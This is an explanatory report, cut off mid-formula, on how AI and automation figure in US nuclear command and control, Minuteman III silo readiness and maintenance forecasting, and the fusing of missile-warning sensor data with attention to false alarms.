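# AI in military command and control: missile silo readiness, missile warning and battlefield data

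## How nuclear and battlefield command systems work

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. Sensors and units send in reports, staff turn them into a picture of the situation, someone with authority decides what to do, and the decision is sent to the people who act on it. Armed forces have used computers for this since the 1950s. More recently they have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that picks out objects in satellite images, forecasts equipment failures, summarises reports and ranks options. Some headquarters command drones or artillery, while others command nuclear missiles, where a mistake cannot be undone.

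This section uses the American nuclear command system as its main example because most of the public record is about it. The United States publishes handbooks, budgets and testimony, while Russia and China publish much less.

### The five functions of NC3

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of systems that warn of attack, support the leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. The American version comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects it to cost $154 billion to sustain and modernise from 2025 through 2034. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces how it grew programme by programme over decades, without being designed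 as a whole. Many of its parts also serve conventional missions, which analysts call entanglement.

In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, officials divide the work into five functions:

- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about friendly forces, foreign forces and events of interest. An analyst who checks whether a rocket leaving a foreign launch site carries a satellite or a weapon is doing it.
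- Planning is the writing and revising of plans for using nuclear weapons. If Russia dismantles some silos under a treaty, planners take them off the target list.
- Decision-making covers the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons, such as a secure call in which generals brief the president.
- Force direction puts a decision to launch, stop or disable weapons into effect. A command centre does this when it sends a coded order to a launch crew.
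- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of the forces. A maintenance team takes a missile off alert to replace a faulty part, and the crew that watches the missile reports it as unavailable.

The wording for these functions varies between documents. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, uses the list from the government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where planning appears as "adaptive nuclear planning", the ability to build new strike options during a crisis. Cortino and Murphy expect the functions to become hard to separate when leaders are short of time. They are still worth distinguishing, because a wrong software output has very different consequences in each. A bad forecast about a silo's cooling equipment wastes a technician's day, while a bad assessment of a radar track can lead to a call to the president.

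### From a satellite to a silo

If a ballistic missile is launched from Russia toward the United States, infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of its engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning organisation in Colorado Springs; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs American nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the rest of the path, partly from interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official.

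The Department of Defense divides missile warning into four steps. Surveillance means detecting and reporting the event. Correlation combines the sensor data with intelligence about what the other side is doing. In the warning step, automated displays show the event and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. Assessment means judging how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America, this judgement is based on the sensor data and the NORAD commander's view of whether those data are valid. About ten minutes after launch, radars at one or more of five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect the missile in mid-flight. This provides dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles.

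Meanwhile, the officers on duty have started a threat conference, a scripted call over secure lines that brings in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. Hays describes an initial session on the warning data, then a missile attack conference once the signs of a launch are stronger, then an execution conference that oversees the sending of orders. In Knight-Boyle's account, which uses other names, advisers discuss the threat in an emergency conference, and a formal nuclear decision conference begins only when the president wants to talk about strike options. Either way, the activity builds from the bottom up, as Kehler told her, so an alarm that the staff can explain away may never reach the White House. In a massive surprise attack, though, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer at the Pentagon would probably bring in the president immediately.

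Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the generals have to agree, and neither can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one, ask for a new one, or do nothing. Strategic Command can draw up a new option fairly quickly if it involves a few weapons, but a crisis would not leave time to plan a strike with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives. To give an order, the president uses a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves to the officers receiving the order that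 they are dealing with the president, but it does not launch the weapons.

Officers in the National Military Command Center then turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a coded order of about 150 characters. According to Knight-Boyle, it contains the strike plan, the launch time, and codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons, and the officers could send it within a minute. Crews in the launch control centres are among those who receive it. From these underground posts, each crew monitors a group of silo-based missiles and can launch them on orders. The two officers in each centre open a safe, compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card, enter the number of the strike plan and unlock the missiles. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and launch depends on a vote among them. If an attack has knocked out the launch control centres, a crew aboard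 a Navy E-6B aircraft can launch the missiles from the air. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, though a bomber can still turn around.

A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive. If radar confirmation comes at minute ten, officers have 20 minutes to brief the president, verify his identity, send the order and get the missiles out of their silos. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think this leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time, which would leave almost no time for a decision. Knight-Boyle notes that, under this pressure, a president may decide before the ground radars have added anything to the satellite data. America's own submarines need about 15 minutes to get ready after an order arrives, but they are largely free of this time pressure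 because an attacker would have to find them to destroy them before they launch.

### Always and never

Nuclear command systems must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. Specialists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

Measures that ensure a valid order gets through tend to conflict with safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. Spare command posts, alternative radio links and crews on constant alert make it harder for an enemy to block an order. The Air Force always keeps an E-4B, a converted airliner that serves as a flying command post, ready to take off within minutes. But every extra post and link is another place where something can go wrong. Locks and checks, in turn, can delay a valid order. Most American nuclear weapons carry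 permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming until someone supplies the right code, and Hays points out that their designers deliberately built in delay. Under two-person control, two authorised people must each confirm and carry out a critical step. Split knowledge also ensures that no single person has all the information that the step requires.

Two-person control applies to launch officers but not to the president, who can order a launch alone. If something distorts what the president sees or hears in the few minutes available to decide, no second person has the power to block the resulting order. This is one reason why the worry about AI in nuclear command is only partly about a computer launching missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general, regards automated launch authority as a well-understood danger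 that governments could ban fairly easily. He is more troubled by AI that shapes leaders' understanding of a crisis without their knowing it.

### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

Launch on warning means launching in response to sensor evidence of an attack, before the attacking warheads arrive. Riding out an attack means waiting until it is over and then responding with whatever survives. The choice matters most for missiles in silos, which cannot move and whose locations an enemy knows.

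"Launch under attack" is used less consistently. The Congressional Research Service uses it for a prompt launch before most of the attacking warheads have detonated, which overlaps heavily with launch on warning. Hays reserves it for a launch after the first nuclear detonations on American or allied territory, and calls the earlier option "launch on tactical warning". The president would know the attack was real under Hays's definition, but might have only sensor data under the other. An official who defends the option of launching under attack has therefore not made clear whether the country would launch on a warning alone.

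No rule obliges an American president to launch on warning. Defenders of the current posture make this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, and add that American forces can withstand an initial attack. Critics reply that having the option creates the time pressure, and that a president could have acted on several false warnings during the Cold War. The US government deliberately keeps its intentions vague. A software fault in a warning display is far more dangerous in a country that might launch on warning than in one that would ride out an attack before responding.

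Other nuclear states face the same problem with different equipment. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) groups Russia with the United States because both run vast Cold War systems that link hundreds of sites, satellites and aircraft under a single decision-maker. By its account, China has a much simpler system and little old hardware to retrofit, so it can adopt new technology faster. That description may be out of date, because it draws on the Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report--NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019). China has been expanding its nuclear arsenal since then, which presumably means more sensors and links to manage. There is little public evidence on AI inside Russia's or China's nuclear command.

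### Command on the battlefield

A conventional headquarters also turns reports into orders, but it can usually change a bad decision within hours. In a single day, the staff of a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, might reroute a convoy, send a drone to watch a different road, move an air-defence battery and postpone a fuel delivery. Nobody can undo a strike, but the harm is more limited than that of a nuclear launch, and the staff follow up with a battle damage assessment, a check of what the weapon hit and what effect it had.

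People on a battlefield sometimes find out whether they identified a target correctly. If a program keeps labelling tractors as armoured vehicles, soldiers will eventually reach one of the tractors, and engineers can use the case to correct the program. The feedback is incomplete, because nobody may ever visit a building that a missile hit at long range, and a wrong identification may go unnoticed. Still, thousands of decisions leave some record of errors.

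Nuclear command has hardly any such record. American sensors have never detected a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody can check how a warning system performs during one. Staff rely on exercises instead. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he sometimes gathered his staff to work through a scenario outside their planning guidance, to train them to react to surprise. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current model or simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis. For the same reason, a tool's good track record in conventional war is weak evidence of how it would perform in nuclear warning.

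Nuclear and battlefield command overlap, however. The National Military Command Center monitors both nuclear forces and conventional operations, and an assessment that an analyst prepared with AI for a conventional purpose can end up in a briefing on nuclear options.

### Four kinds of software

The warning system began using computers in the 1950s. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), one of the first computer networks, linked early warning of Soviet bombers to the centres that controlled interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. After the Soviet Union acquired an intercontinental missile in 1957, the Air Force began the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that covered the shortest routes over the pole. Cortino and Murphy say it was completed in 1961, while Hays says 1967.

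Much of today's automation still follows written rules. For example, an engineer specifies that a heat source above a certain strength on a ballistic path triggers an alert. Saltini and colleagues describe such preset thresholds in American missile warning. They also describe programs that track the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone polling the units, and programs that compose the emergency message once a person has decided. Even if a rule is badly chosen, an engineer can read it and find out why it triggered.

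A trained classifier is built from labelled examples and contains no such readable rule. Engineers supply thousands of these examples, such as pictures of missile launchers and lorries, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. Given a new picture, the program produces a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.93". The score depends on patterns in the training pictures, and it can be high even for an object unlike any of them. The computer-vision models in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, are of this type.

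A large language model is an AI model that is trained on text and can answer questions, summarise and propose actions in words. Its mistakes are easy to miss because it writes fluently. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that such models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for the intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. They have become much more capable since then, but that does not necessarily mean an officer can check their reasoning in ten minutes.

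A software agent, often built around a language model, carries out a series of steps towards a goal. It might search a database, run another program on the results and send someone a message. Unlike a classifier, whose label has no effect until a person or another program uses it, an agent can act on its own conclusions. Its designers can prevent this by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must authorise an action before the agent can take it.

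Only rule-based AI has a long, documented history in NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that work to integrate newer AI is already under way, based on public statements by General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, and on partnerships between AI companies and the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Saltini and colleagues have the stronger case on intentions, since Cotton had told the Senate in March 2025 that he saw opportunities to move toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Their case is weaker on actual use, because the laboratory partnerships concern research, and using a language model to help a weapons scientist is very different from using one to help a warning officer. It is not publicly known whether any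 warning officer already has such help.

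## Silo readiness: knowing which missiles can be launched

AI's role in maintaining American nuclear missiles is better documented than its role in missile warning. The Air Force has bought software to predict faults in its silo-based missiles, and in July 2026 it asked companies about an AI agent that could search the scattered records on them. Both concern silo readiness, meaning whether a missile, its silo and its links to the launch crew are in a condition to carry out an order.

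Officials use "readiness" loosely to mean any of three things. Live status is what the equipment is reporting to the launch crew now. Forecast health is an estimate of how soon a part will fail or need replacing. Commanders set the alert level, which determines how quickly their forces must be able to act. A silo's equipment can respond to every status query today even if one of its pumps will fail next month. Raising the alert level puts more crews and aircraft on standby but doesn't repair any equipment.

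The numbers are used loosely too. The United States has 400 deployed Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 450 silos. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* reports that the Air Force has to keep all 400 ready to launch at a moment's notice. But a deployed missile can be off alert while technicians work on it. The number that Strategic Command requires on alert is classified, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had to leave it out of the public version of its *ICBM Modernization* (2025).

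### What the launch crew can see

Minuteman III entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years. Buried cables connect each launch control centre to the ten silos it is responsible for. Computers in the centre regularly query every missile about its condition, and the results appear on a console that the Air Force installed in the mid-1990s. An attacker would have to dig to reach this closed network and would need much more than that to break into it, according to a report in Newsday. But technicians also have to dig up and splice the cables whenever the Air Force wants to isolate one missile for a test, and the cables now contain hundreds of splices.

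A silo's routine response shows that the equipment is responding, but is only partial evidence that the missile would launch. Crews run a longer check, called OLYMPIC PLAY, once a month in each squadron. They send a set of commands and queries to every silo on alert, and the wing scores the responses under rules in Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023). A silo passes, passes with an anomaly that would not prevent a launch, or fails because of an anomaly that would. The first response counts, even if the crew clears the fault a few minutes later. At least twice a month, the Air Force also tests the silos' radio link to the E-6B, the airborne backup.

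Silos that are already off alert when OLYMPIC PLAY begins are exempt, so the pass rate doesn't cover every deployed missile. Suppose that 10 of the 400 missiles are off alert and 4 of the other 390 fail. The pass rate is 386 out of 390, or 99%, but only 96.5% of the deployed missiles have passed. An engineer studying equipment reliability would want the 99% figure, while the 96.5% figure would be more useful to a commander who needs to know how many missiles he could use today.

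### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, the five launch control centres of the 319th Missile Squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with their 50 missiles. The centres take turns to send queries over shared cables, and one began transmitting in the wrong time slot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Crews received error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

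The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem and moved control of all 50 missiles to one centre. Meanwhile, security forces went to every silo in case someone had broken in. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that these checks took several hours. Investigators later traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of fully seated in its slot.

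The missiles had no fault, but the crews had lost the means of checking them, so a warning that a silo was "down" described the problem poorly. A readiness display therefore needs a separate category for "unknown". Without one, a program would have reported 50 broken missiles that morning if it counted every silo that stopped reporting as broken, or none if it displayed each silo's last valid status.

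People disagree about whether anyone could have launched the missiles during those 45 minutes. Thomas said that the squadron's wartime capability was never significantly affected, because backup systems were available. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told NBC News that the missiles were "not launchable", because the centres' computers were out of sync and the airborne backup was not in position. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had not activated the backups because the country was not on a high state of alert. Thomas was therefore describing what the Air Force could have done with some preparation, while Blair was describing what it could have done immediately. If a Russian missile had been 30 minutes away, the ability to launch would have depended on how quickly an aircraft could get within radio range.

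The outage made little difference to deterrence. It affected about 3% of the country's ready warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs*, and the submarines and bombers were unaffected. But a commander counting on those 50 missiles would have been badly misinformed.

The investigation found that the same problem had occurred in 1998 and that the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations from that incident. One was to lay a straightedge across the circuit cards after replacing any of them. The investigators thought this might have prevented the 2010 outage entirely, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. An AI search tool could help a technician find such advice, but someone would still have to follow it.

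### Forecasting faults in an old missile

For most of the missile's history, the Air Force ran silo equipment until it broke. In 2017 it began to change this by scheduling regular overhauls, which Young describes in *Programmed Depot Maintenance*. It planned to refurbish 57 silos and six launch control centres a year, so that all 450 silos and 45 centres would be overhauled about every eight years.

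The programme came with a "predictive health measure", a score for each silo and control centre that helps a missile wing decide where to send its limited maintenance teams. The score compares a site's health with what it should be at that point in the eight-year cycle. It doesn't measure the chance that a missile will launch, so a silo with worn shock absorbers and an old cooling unit might score badly and still launch its missile when ordered.

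The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which manages the missile, later gave the software company Virtualitics a contract to use its AI prediction tool for Minuteman III maintenance. AIwire (2022) reported that the models were also supposed to account for parts supplies and maintainers' schedules when recommending work. These accounts are good evidence that the contract was awarded, but they rely on the vendor and date from around the time of the award, so they are poor evidence of how well the tool works.

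A 2008 silo fire is an example of the danger such a tool would have to detect. Investigators for Air Force Space Command, which then ran the missiles, found that a modified battery charger with a loose connection had overcharged the batteries for up to 11 weeks and filled the equipment room with hydrogen. A new environmental control system had cut off the fresh air that might have cleared the gas. Because the danger came from the combination, someone reading only the charger's repair record or only the drawings for the new ventilation could easily have missed it.

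Forecasts matter more now because the replacement missile, Sentinel, is late. Its first flight has slipped about four years, to March 2028, and the programme will cost at least $141 billion, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). The Air Force had expected to retire Minuteman III in 2036 and may now need it until 2050. The Minuteman III programme office considers this feasible. Liang (2025), in *GAO*, notes that this conclusion calls into question earlier official statements that the missile's life could not be extended again.

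Officials told GAO that the missile itself is performing well but that they are unsure about the ground electronics, including basic components such as resistors and capacitors. In May 2026 the Nuclear Weapons Center was still asking contractors how they could help keep the guidance system working until 2050. Much of the infrastructure is original equipment, so a forecasting model would have to predict how it will perform at ages for which no failure records exist. Flight tests could provide some of the missing data on the missiles, but they use up scarce parts, and the Air Force has had a waiver since 2020 to conduct fewer of them.

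Sentinel should eventually make readiness data easier to collect, because digital links will connect the people who operate, maintain and guard the missiles. Those links also create weaknesses that Minuteman's analogue equipment never had. The programme's manager told Newsday that Sentinel would still run on a closed network, with extra security at its boundary and inside it. Crews will still validate and carry out launch orders. But as of February 2026, the Air Force and its contractor had not finalised the software design, so nobody can yet assess how well those protections will work.

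### The July 2026 request for an AI agent

On 24 July 2026 the Nuclear Weapons Center published a request for information about an AI tool for Minuteman III. The programme keeps its data in about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives, and has no way to govern them centrally. Staff spend many hours compiling records to answer questions such as when a part may need replacing.

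According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force wants an AI agent that can combine design drawings, maintenance data and other records in a single interface in near-real time. An engineer might ask which silos still have a certain model of battery charger and when a technician last opened each one. The Air Force and the contractor would negotiate how much manual work the tool must save. The notice gives AI no role in launching or operating the missiles.

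The first phase would cover only controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The Air Force might later add data classified as secret. Since the number of missiles required on alert is classified, the first version presumably could not show how many missiles are available for launch. An agent that combines records from 60 systems would also create a security problem, because unclassified information can reveal classified relationships when read together. Strategic Command withheld some unclassified passages for this reason when it released a document on weapons testing in 2020.

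The Air Force's earlier attempts to build a central digital system failed "due to a range of challenges", according to the notice, which does not explain what they were. One earlier project, Teamcenter, had very similar aims. McCrea wrote in *Minuteman III program embraces digital sustainment tool* that it would consolidate the programme's data and visualise the health of the fleet. It is not clear whether Teamcenter was one of the failed attempts.

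Some of the difficulty probably starts in the field. Maintainers work outdoors at minus 20 or even minus 40 degrees, and they have sometimes found a binder and pen more dependable than a tablet. Crews in Montana tried tracking equipment with radio tags, but the tags created security vulnerabilities. If a technician writes a repair in a binder on Monday and someone types it in on Thursday, an agent will show the old status for three days, even if it refreshes every minute.

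There was no public sign of a contract for the agent by early December 2026. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* was market research, with no funding or commitment attached. Breaking Defense reported that replies were due in August, while a summary of the notice gives 8 October, so the Air Force may have extended the deadline. Two other awards are easy to confuse with it:

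- A week and a half before the request, Air (2026), a software company formerly called Govini, announced a $31 million contract that runs to June 2029. Its platform looks for gaps in the supply of parts for Minuteman III and Sentinel. How it would work with the proposed agent is unclear.
- On 1 December, Singsit (2026), in *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract*, reported a far larger award for systems engineering and integration across the ICBM programmes. It is not evidence that the Air Force has bought the agent.

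The Nuclear Weapons Center's parent command is still at an early stage with its data. In November 2026 it published a plan that begins with about six months of cataloguing its data stores and AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Following a presidential order, the command now calls AI "super intelligence", so a search for "artificial intelligence" could miss a later contract.

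### What a warning flag is worth

Suppose that 8 of the 400 missiles will develop a serious fault in the next month, and that a model catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound missiles. These figures are assumed because the real ones are not public.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Sound | 19.6 | 372.4 | 392 |
| Total | 26.8 | 373.2 | 400 |

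The model flags about 27 missiles, of which about 7 are faulty. Although it detects nine in ten faults, about three in four flags are false alarms because sound missiles far outnumber faulty ones.

This tool is useful to a maintenance chief, who could find nearly all the faults by inspecting 27 silos instead of 400. It would be much less useful for reporting how many missiles are ready to launch. If someone subtracted the flagged missiles from the total, a commander would see 373 available missiles when 392 were sound. If technicians took all 27 off alert for inspection, about 20 good missiles would be out of service unnecessarily.

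The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many missiles develop faults. If 40 missiles were going to develop faults instead of 8, the same model would flag 54, and 36 of those, or two-thirds, would be faulty. An Air Force that tested its model in a year with many faults would therefore overestimate how often its flags would be correct in a year with few.

### Reliability in war plans

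War planners use the average reliability of a missile type to decide how many warheads to assign to a target. They rarely need to know about faults in a particular missile, such as a worn pump. *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (2025), a U.S. Strategic Command instruction dating from June 2020, describes the method. The Nautilus Institute obtained the instruction through a freedom-of-information request, but most of it remains classified. Peter Hayes, the institute's director, quotes the released passages at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

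The central figure is damage expectancy, the probability of achieving the desired level of damage to a target:

Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Probability of arrival = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)

PLS is the chance that the weapon survives until launch. WSR, or weapon system reliability, is the chance that the warhead detonates where it should, leaving aside enemy action. PTP is the chance that the weapon gets through defences, and PCLIP is the chance that it hits terrain on the way. The probability of damage depends on the weapon's yield and accuracy, the height of the explosion and the hardness of the target.

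If a missile survives, meets no defences and clears the terrain, its damage expectancy is its reliability multiplied by its probability of damage. When both are 0.90, damage expectancy is 0.81, so a planner who needs at least 0.80 will assign one warhead. If the true reliability is 0.80, damage expectancy is only 0.72, and the plan falls short without anyone knowing. Two warheads would raise it to 0.92, but only if their failures are independent, and the failures of two missiles from the squadron at F.E. Warren would not have been independent on the morning of the outage.

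Planners cannot easily check such a figure, because flight tests are few. If nine out of ten tests succeed, the best estimate is 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Pooling results over many years narrows the interval but mixes newer missiles with older ones.

Strategic Command separately measures the chance that crews receive a valid order and complete every step in time, but does not include it in weapon system reliability or the probability of arrival. In Hayes's example, a missile has a reliability of 0.90 and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving and acting on the order, so the combined figure is 0.765. He argues that leaving out the crew's chance may give commanders false confidence and make a president more inclined to use nuclear weapons.

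His arithmetic is right, but the claim about presidents is speculative. A president with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to weigh 0.90 against 0.77. Hayes also cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who thought communications under nuclear attack would change too quickly for a single probability to mean anything. If Carter was right, multiplying in one more number would make the result look more complete without making it much more trustworthy. It would be better to report the crew and communications figure separately, with its uncertainty, alongside the product.

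AI-processed maintenance data could enter these calculations, because the instruction lets the armed services supplement test results with other information if they state its source. If they included a model's estimates, one systematic error could affect every plan that uses Minuteman III. There is no public sign that the Air Force intends to use the proposed agent this way.

### How a wrong figure could mislead a commander

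If a missile looks ready but fails to launch, the commander may leave its target uncovered or send a second missile too late. Commanders' plans allow for some of these failures.

A false report that many missiles are unavailable could be worse in a crisis. If engineers updated the fault model and accidentally raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the number of flagged missiles would jump overnight from 27 to 66. If the display did not mention the update, an officer might reasonably wonder whether an enemy had sabotaged the force. In 2010 the Air Force had hours to send guards to 50 silos to rule out a break-in, but in a crisis there might be less time. The president might feel pressure to act before losing more missiles, even though he had lost none.

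An agent that reads dozens of databases could also hide disagreements between them. One record might list a missile as repaired while another shows the replacement part still in a warehouse. A person compiling the report by hand would probably call the missile wing, but software that has to produce a single answer may pick one record and present it without any sign of doubt. A safer display would give the source and time of each report and show confirmed faults, forecasts and missing answers separately.

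For now, the main protection is that launch crews get their information from the silos over the buried cables, so a mistake in a maintenance database does not change what they see. That protection would weaken if the Air Force merged forecasts and live reports into a single readiness figure for senior commanders, who are further from the equipment and less likely to notice that something is wrong.

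American audits and contract notices cannot show how Russian or Chinese commanders learn which of their missiles work, or whether they use AI to find out. Satellite pictures help only a little, because analysts can use them to count silos and watch maintenance lorries but not to tell whether a missile would respond to its crew's commands. Any outside estimate of how many Russian or Chinese missiles could be launched today is therefore much less reliable than a count of their silos.

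## Missile warning: combining sensor data and avoiding false alarms

Crews who watch for foreign missiles have only heat and radar echoes to go on, and most of what their equipment picks up is harmless. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Together, those numbers would mean about five real events a month, but rockets carry satellites into orbit several times a week, so the two figures probably count different things. Still, false alarms far outnumber real launches.

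Most false alarms are false tracks, in which software has joined a few detections into a moving object that is not a missile. An operator dismisses these at a console. Very rarely, an error gets further and looks to senior officers like an attack on the country. Software that removes false tracks from an operator's screen will not necessarily prevent a false report of an attack, because the two tend to have different causes.

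### The warning chain, step by step

Satellites usually detect a launch first, because an infrared sensor 36,000 kilometres away can pick out a rocket's hot exhaust against the Earth. The main American system is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Its predecessor, the Defense Support Program, began in 1970, and Hays notes that it already used automated recognition of infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background clutter. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force retired the last two of those satellites in September 2026.

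The first launch of Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), the successor to SBIRS, was pushed to 2026, according to Albon (2025) in *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*. SpaceWar's *Raytheon Hands Over Second Next-Gen OPIR Sensor for Space Force* reports that Raytheon has since delivered both sensors for the geosynchronous satellites and that the first satellite is complete. On 1 October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to field the system.

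Software on the ground groups the satellites' detections into tracks, attributing each track to one moving object. The brightness of the plume and the way the object accelerates help identify the type of missile. After three to five minutes, an intercontinental missile's engines burn out and the infrared signal fades. From then on the missile mostly coasts under gravity, so its position and velocity at burnout determine where it will land. An error of one metre per second in the estimated speed can move the predicted impact point by several kilometres, which is why the first estimate of the target is rough.

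The Space Force is replacing this ground software through a programme called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). A warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command said the software improved speed, accuracy and protection against cyberattack, and did not mention AI. Three weeks later the developer, SciTec (2025), announced the same delivery in a statement reposted by SpaceWar. In it, a SciTec executive said that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system dramatically more sensitive. SciTec has a commercial reason to use the term "AI/ML", which could cover anything from an image filter to a trained classifier. Even so, the statement is the best public evidence that machine learning is already running in American missile warning. In April 2026 the Space Force also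 gave Kratos a $446.8 million agreement to build a ground system for satellites in medium orbits and connect it with FORGE (Taylor, 2026, *Ground system for missile warning satellites to be supplied*).

In a separate project, Northrop Grumman developed False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for SBIRS, with funding that a Space Force team won in an internal competition. The program uses dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, to classify the event as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events. The Space Force expected to accept it for operations by March 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

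Accounts differ on whether operators would see the tracks that the software doubts. Sodders describes a tool that reduces the number of false events presented to operators. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNet that the software would mark a track as doubtful but still present it to a person, who would decide. Labelling a track is safer than hiding it, because an operator can still spot a real missile that the software has misjudged, but people would have to review thousands of items a month.

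Radars can track a missile after its engines burn out. They measure its distance and speed directly, which gives a better estimate of where it will land. Besides the five main early-warning sites, Hays lists a radar in North Dakota, another on an Alaskan island, and smaller missile-defence radars in Japan, South Korea and Israel that contribute data. Coverage to the south is weaker because the United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. In 2021 China tested a system that could approach from the south. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered radar data, but there is no public sign that the main warning radars depend on it.

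The next step is data fusion, combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what is there and what it is doing. The United States has done this with conventional software for decades. Its Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the raw feeds and characterises possible threats, according to Saltini and colleagues. The Pentagon now wants AI to do more of this work. In September 2026 it invited proposals for a tool that would fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and display the result within five seconds, or preferably two. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks for alerts with confidence scores that could go to an analyst, feed an automated process, or support a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself unless a person stops it.

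The Pentagon has requested, but not fielded, an AI tool to identify space and missile threats. The request does not mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the tool with the wars in Ukraine and Iran and the shortage of expensive interceptors, which suggests that conventional missile defence is at least one intended use. But the same satellites serve both conventional missile defence and nuclear warning, so the tool's output could also reach nuclear warning officers.

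Finally, people judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. AI has no publicly known role in that judgement. At lower levels of the warning process, operators sometimes still do better than automation. A military profile, DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, reports that one operator beat an automated missile-reporting task every time, improving both speed and accuracy. The profile was written to praise her and does not identify the task, so it is weak evidence about automation in general.

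### What an alarm is worth

As with the maintenance flags, most alarms will be false even if the sensor is excellent, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given period is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack. These figures are assumptions, because the real performance of the sensors is secret and nobody can measure the true chance of an attack.

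Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

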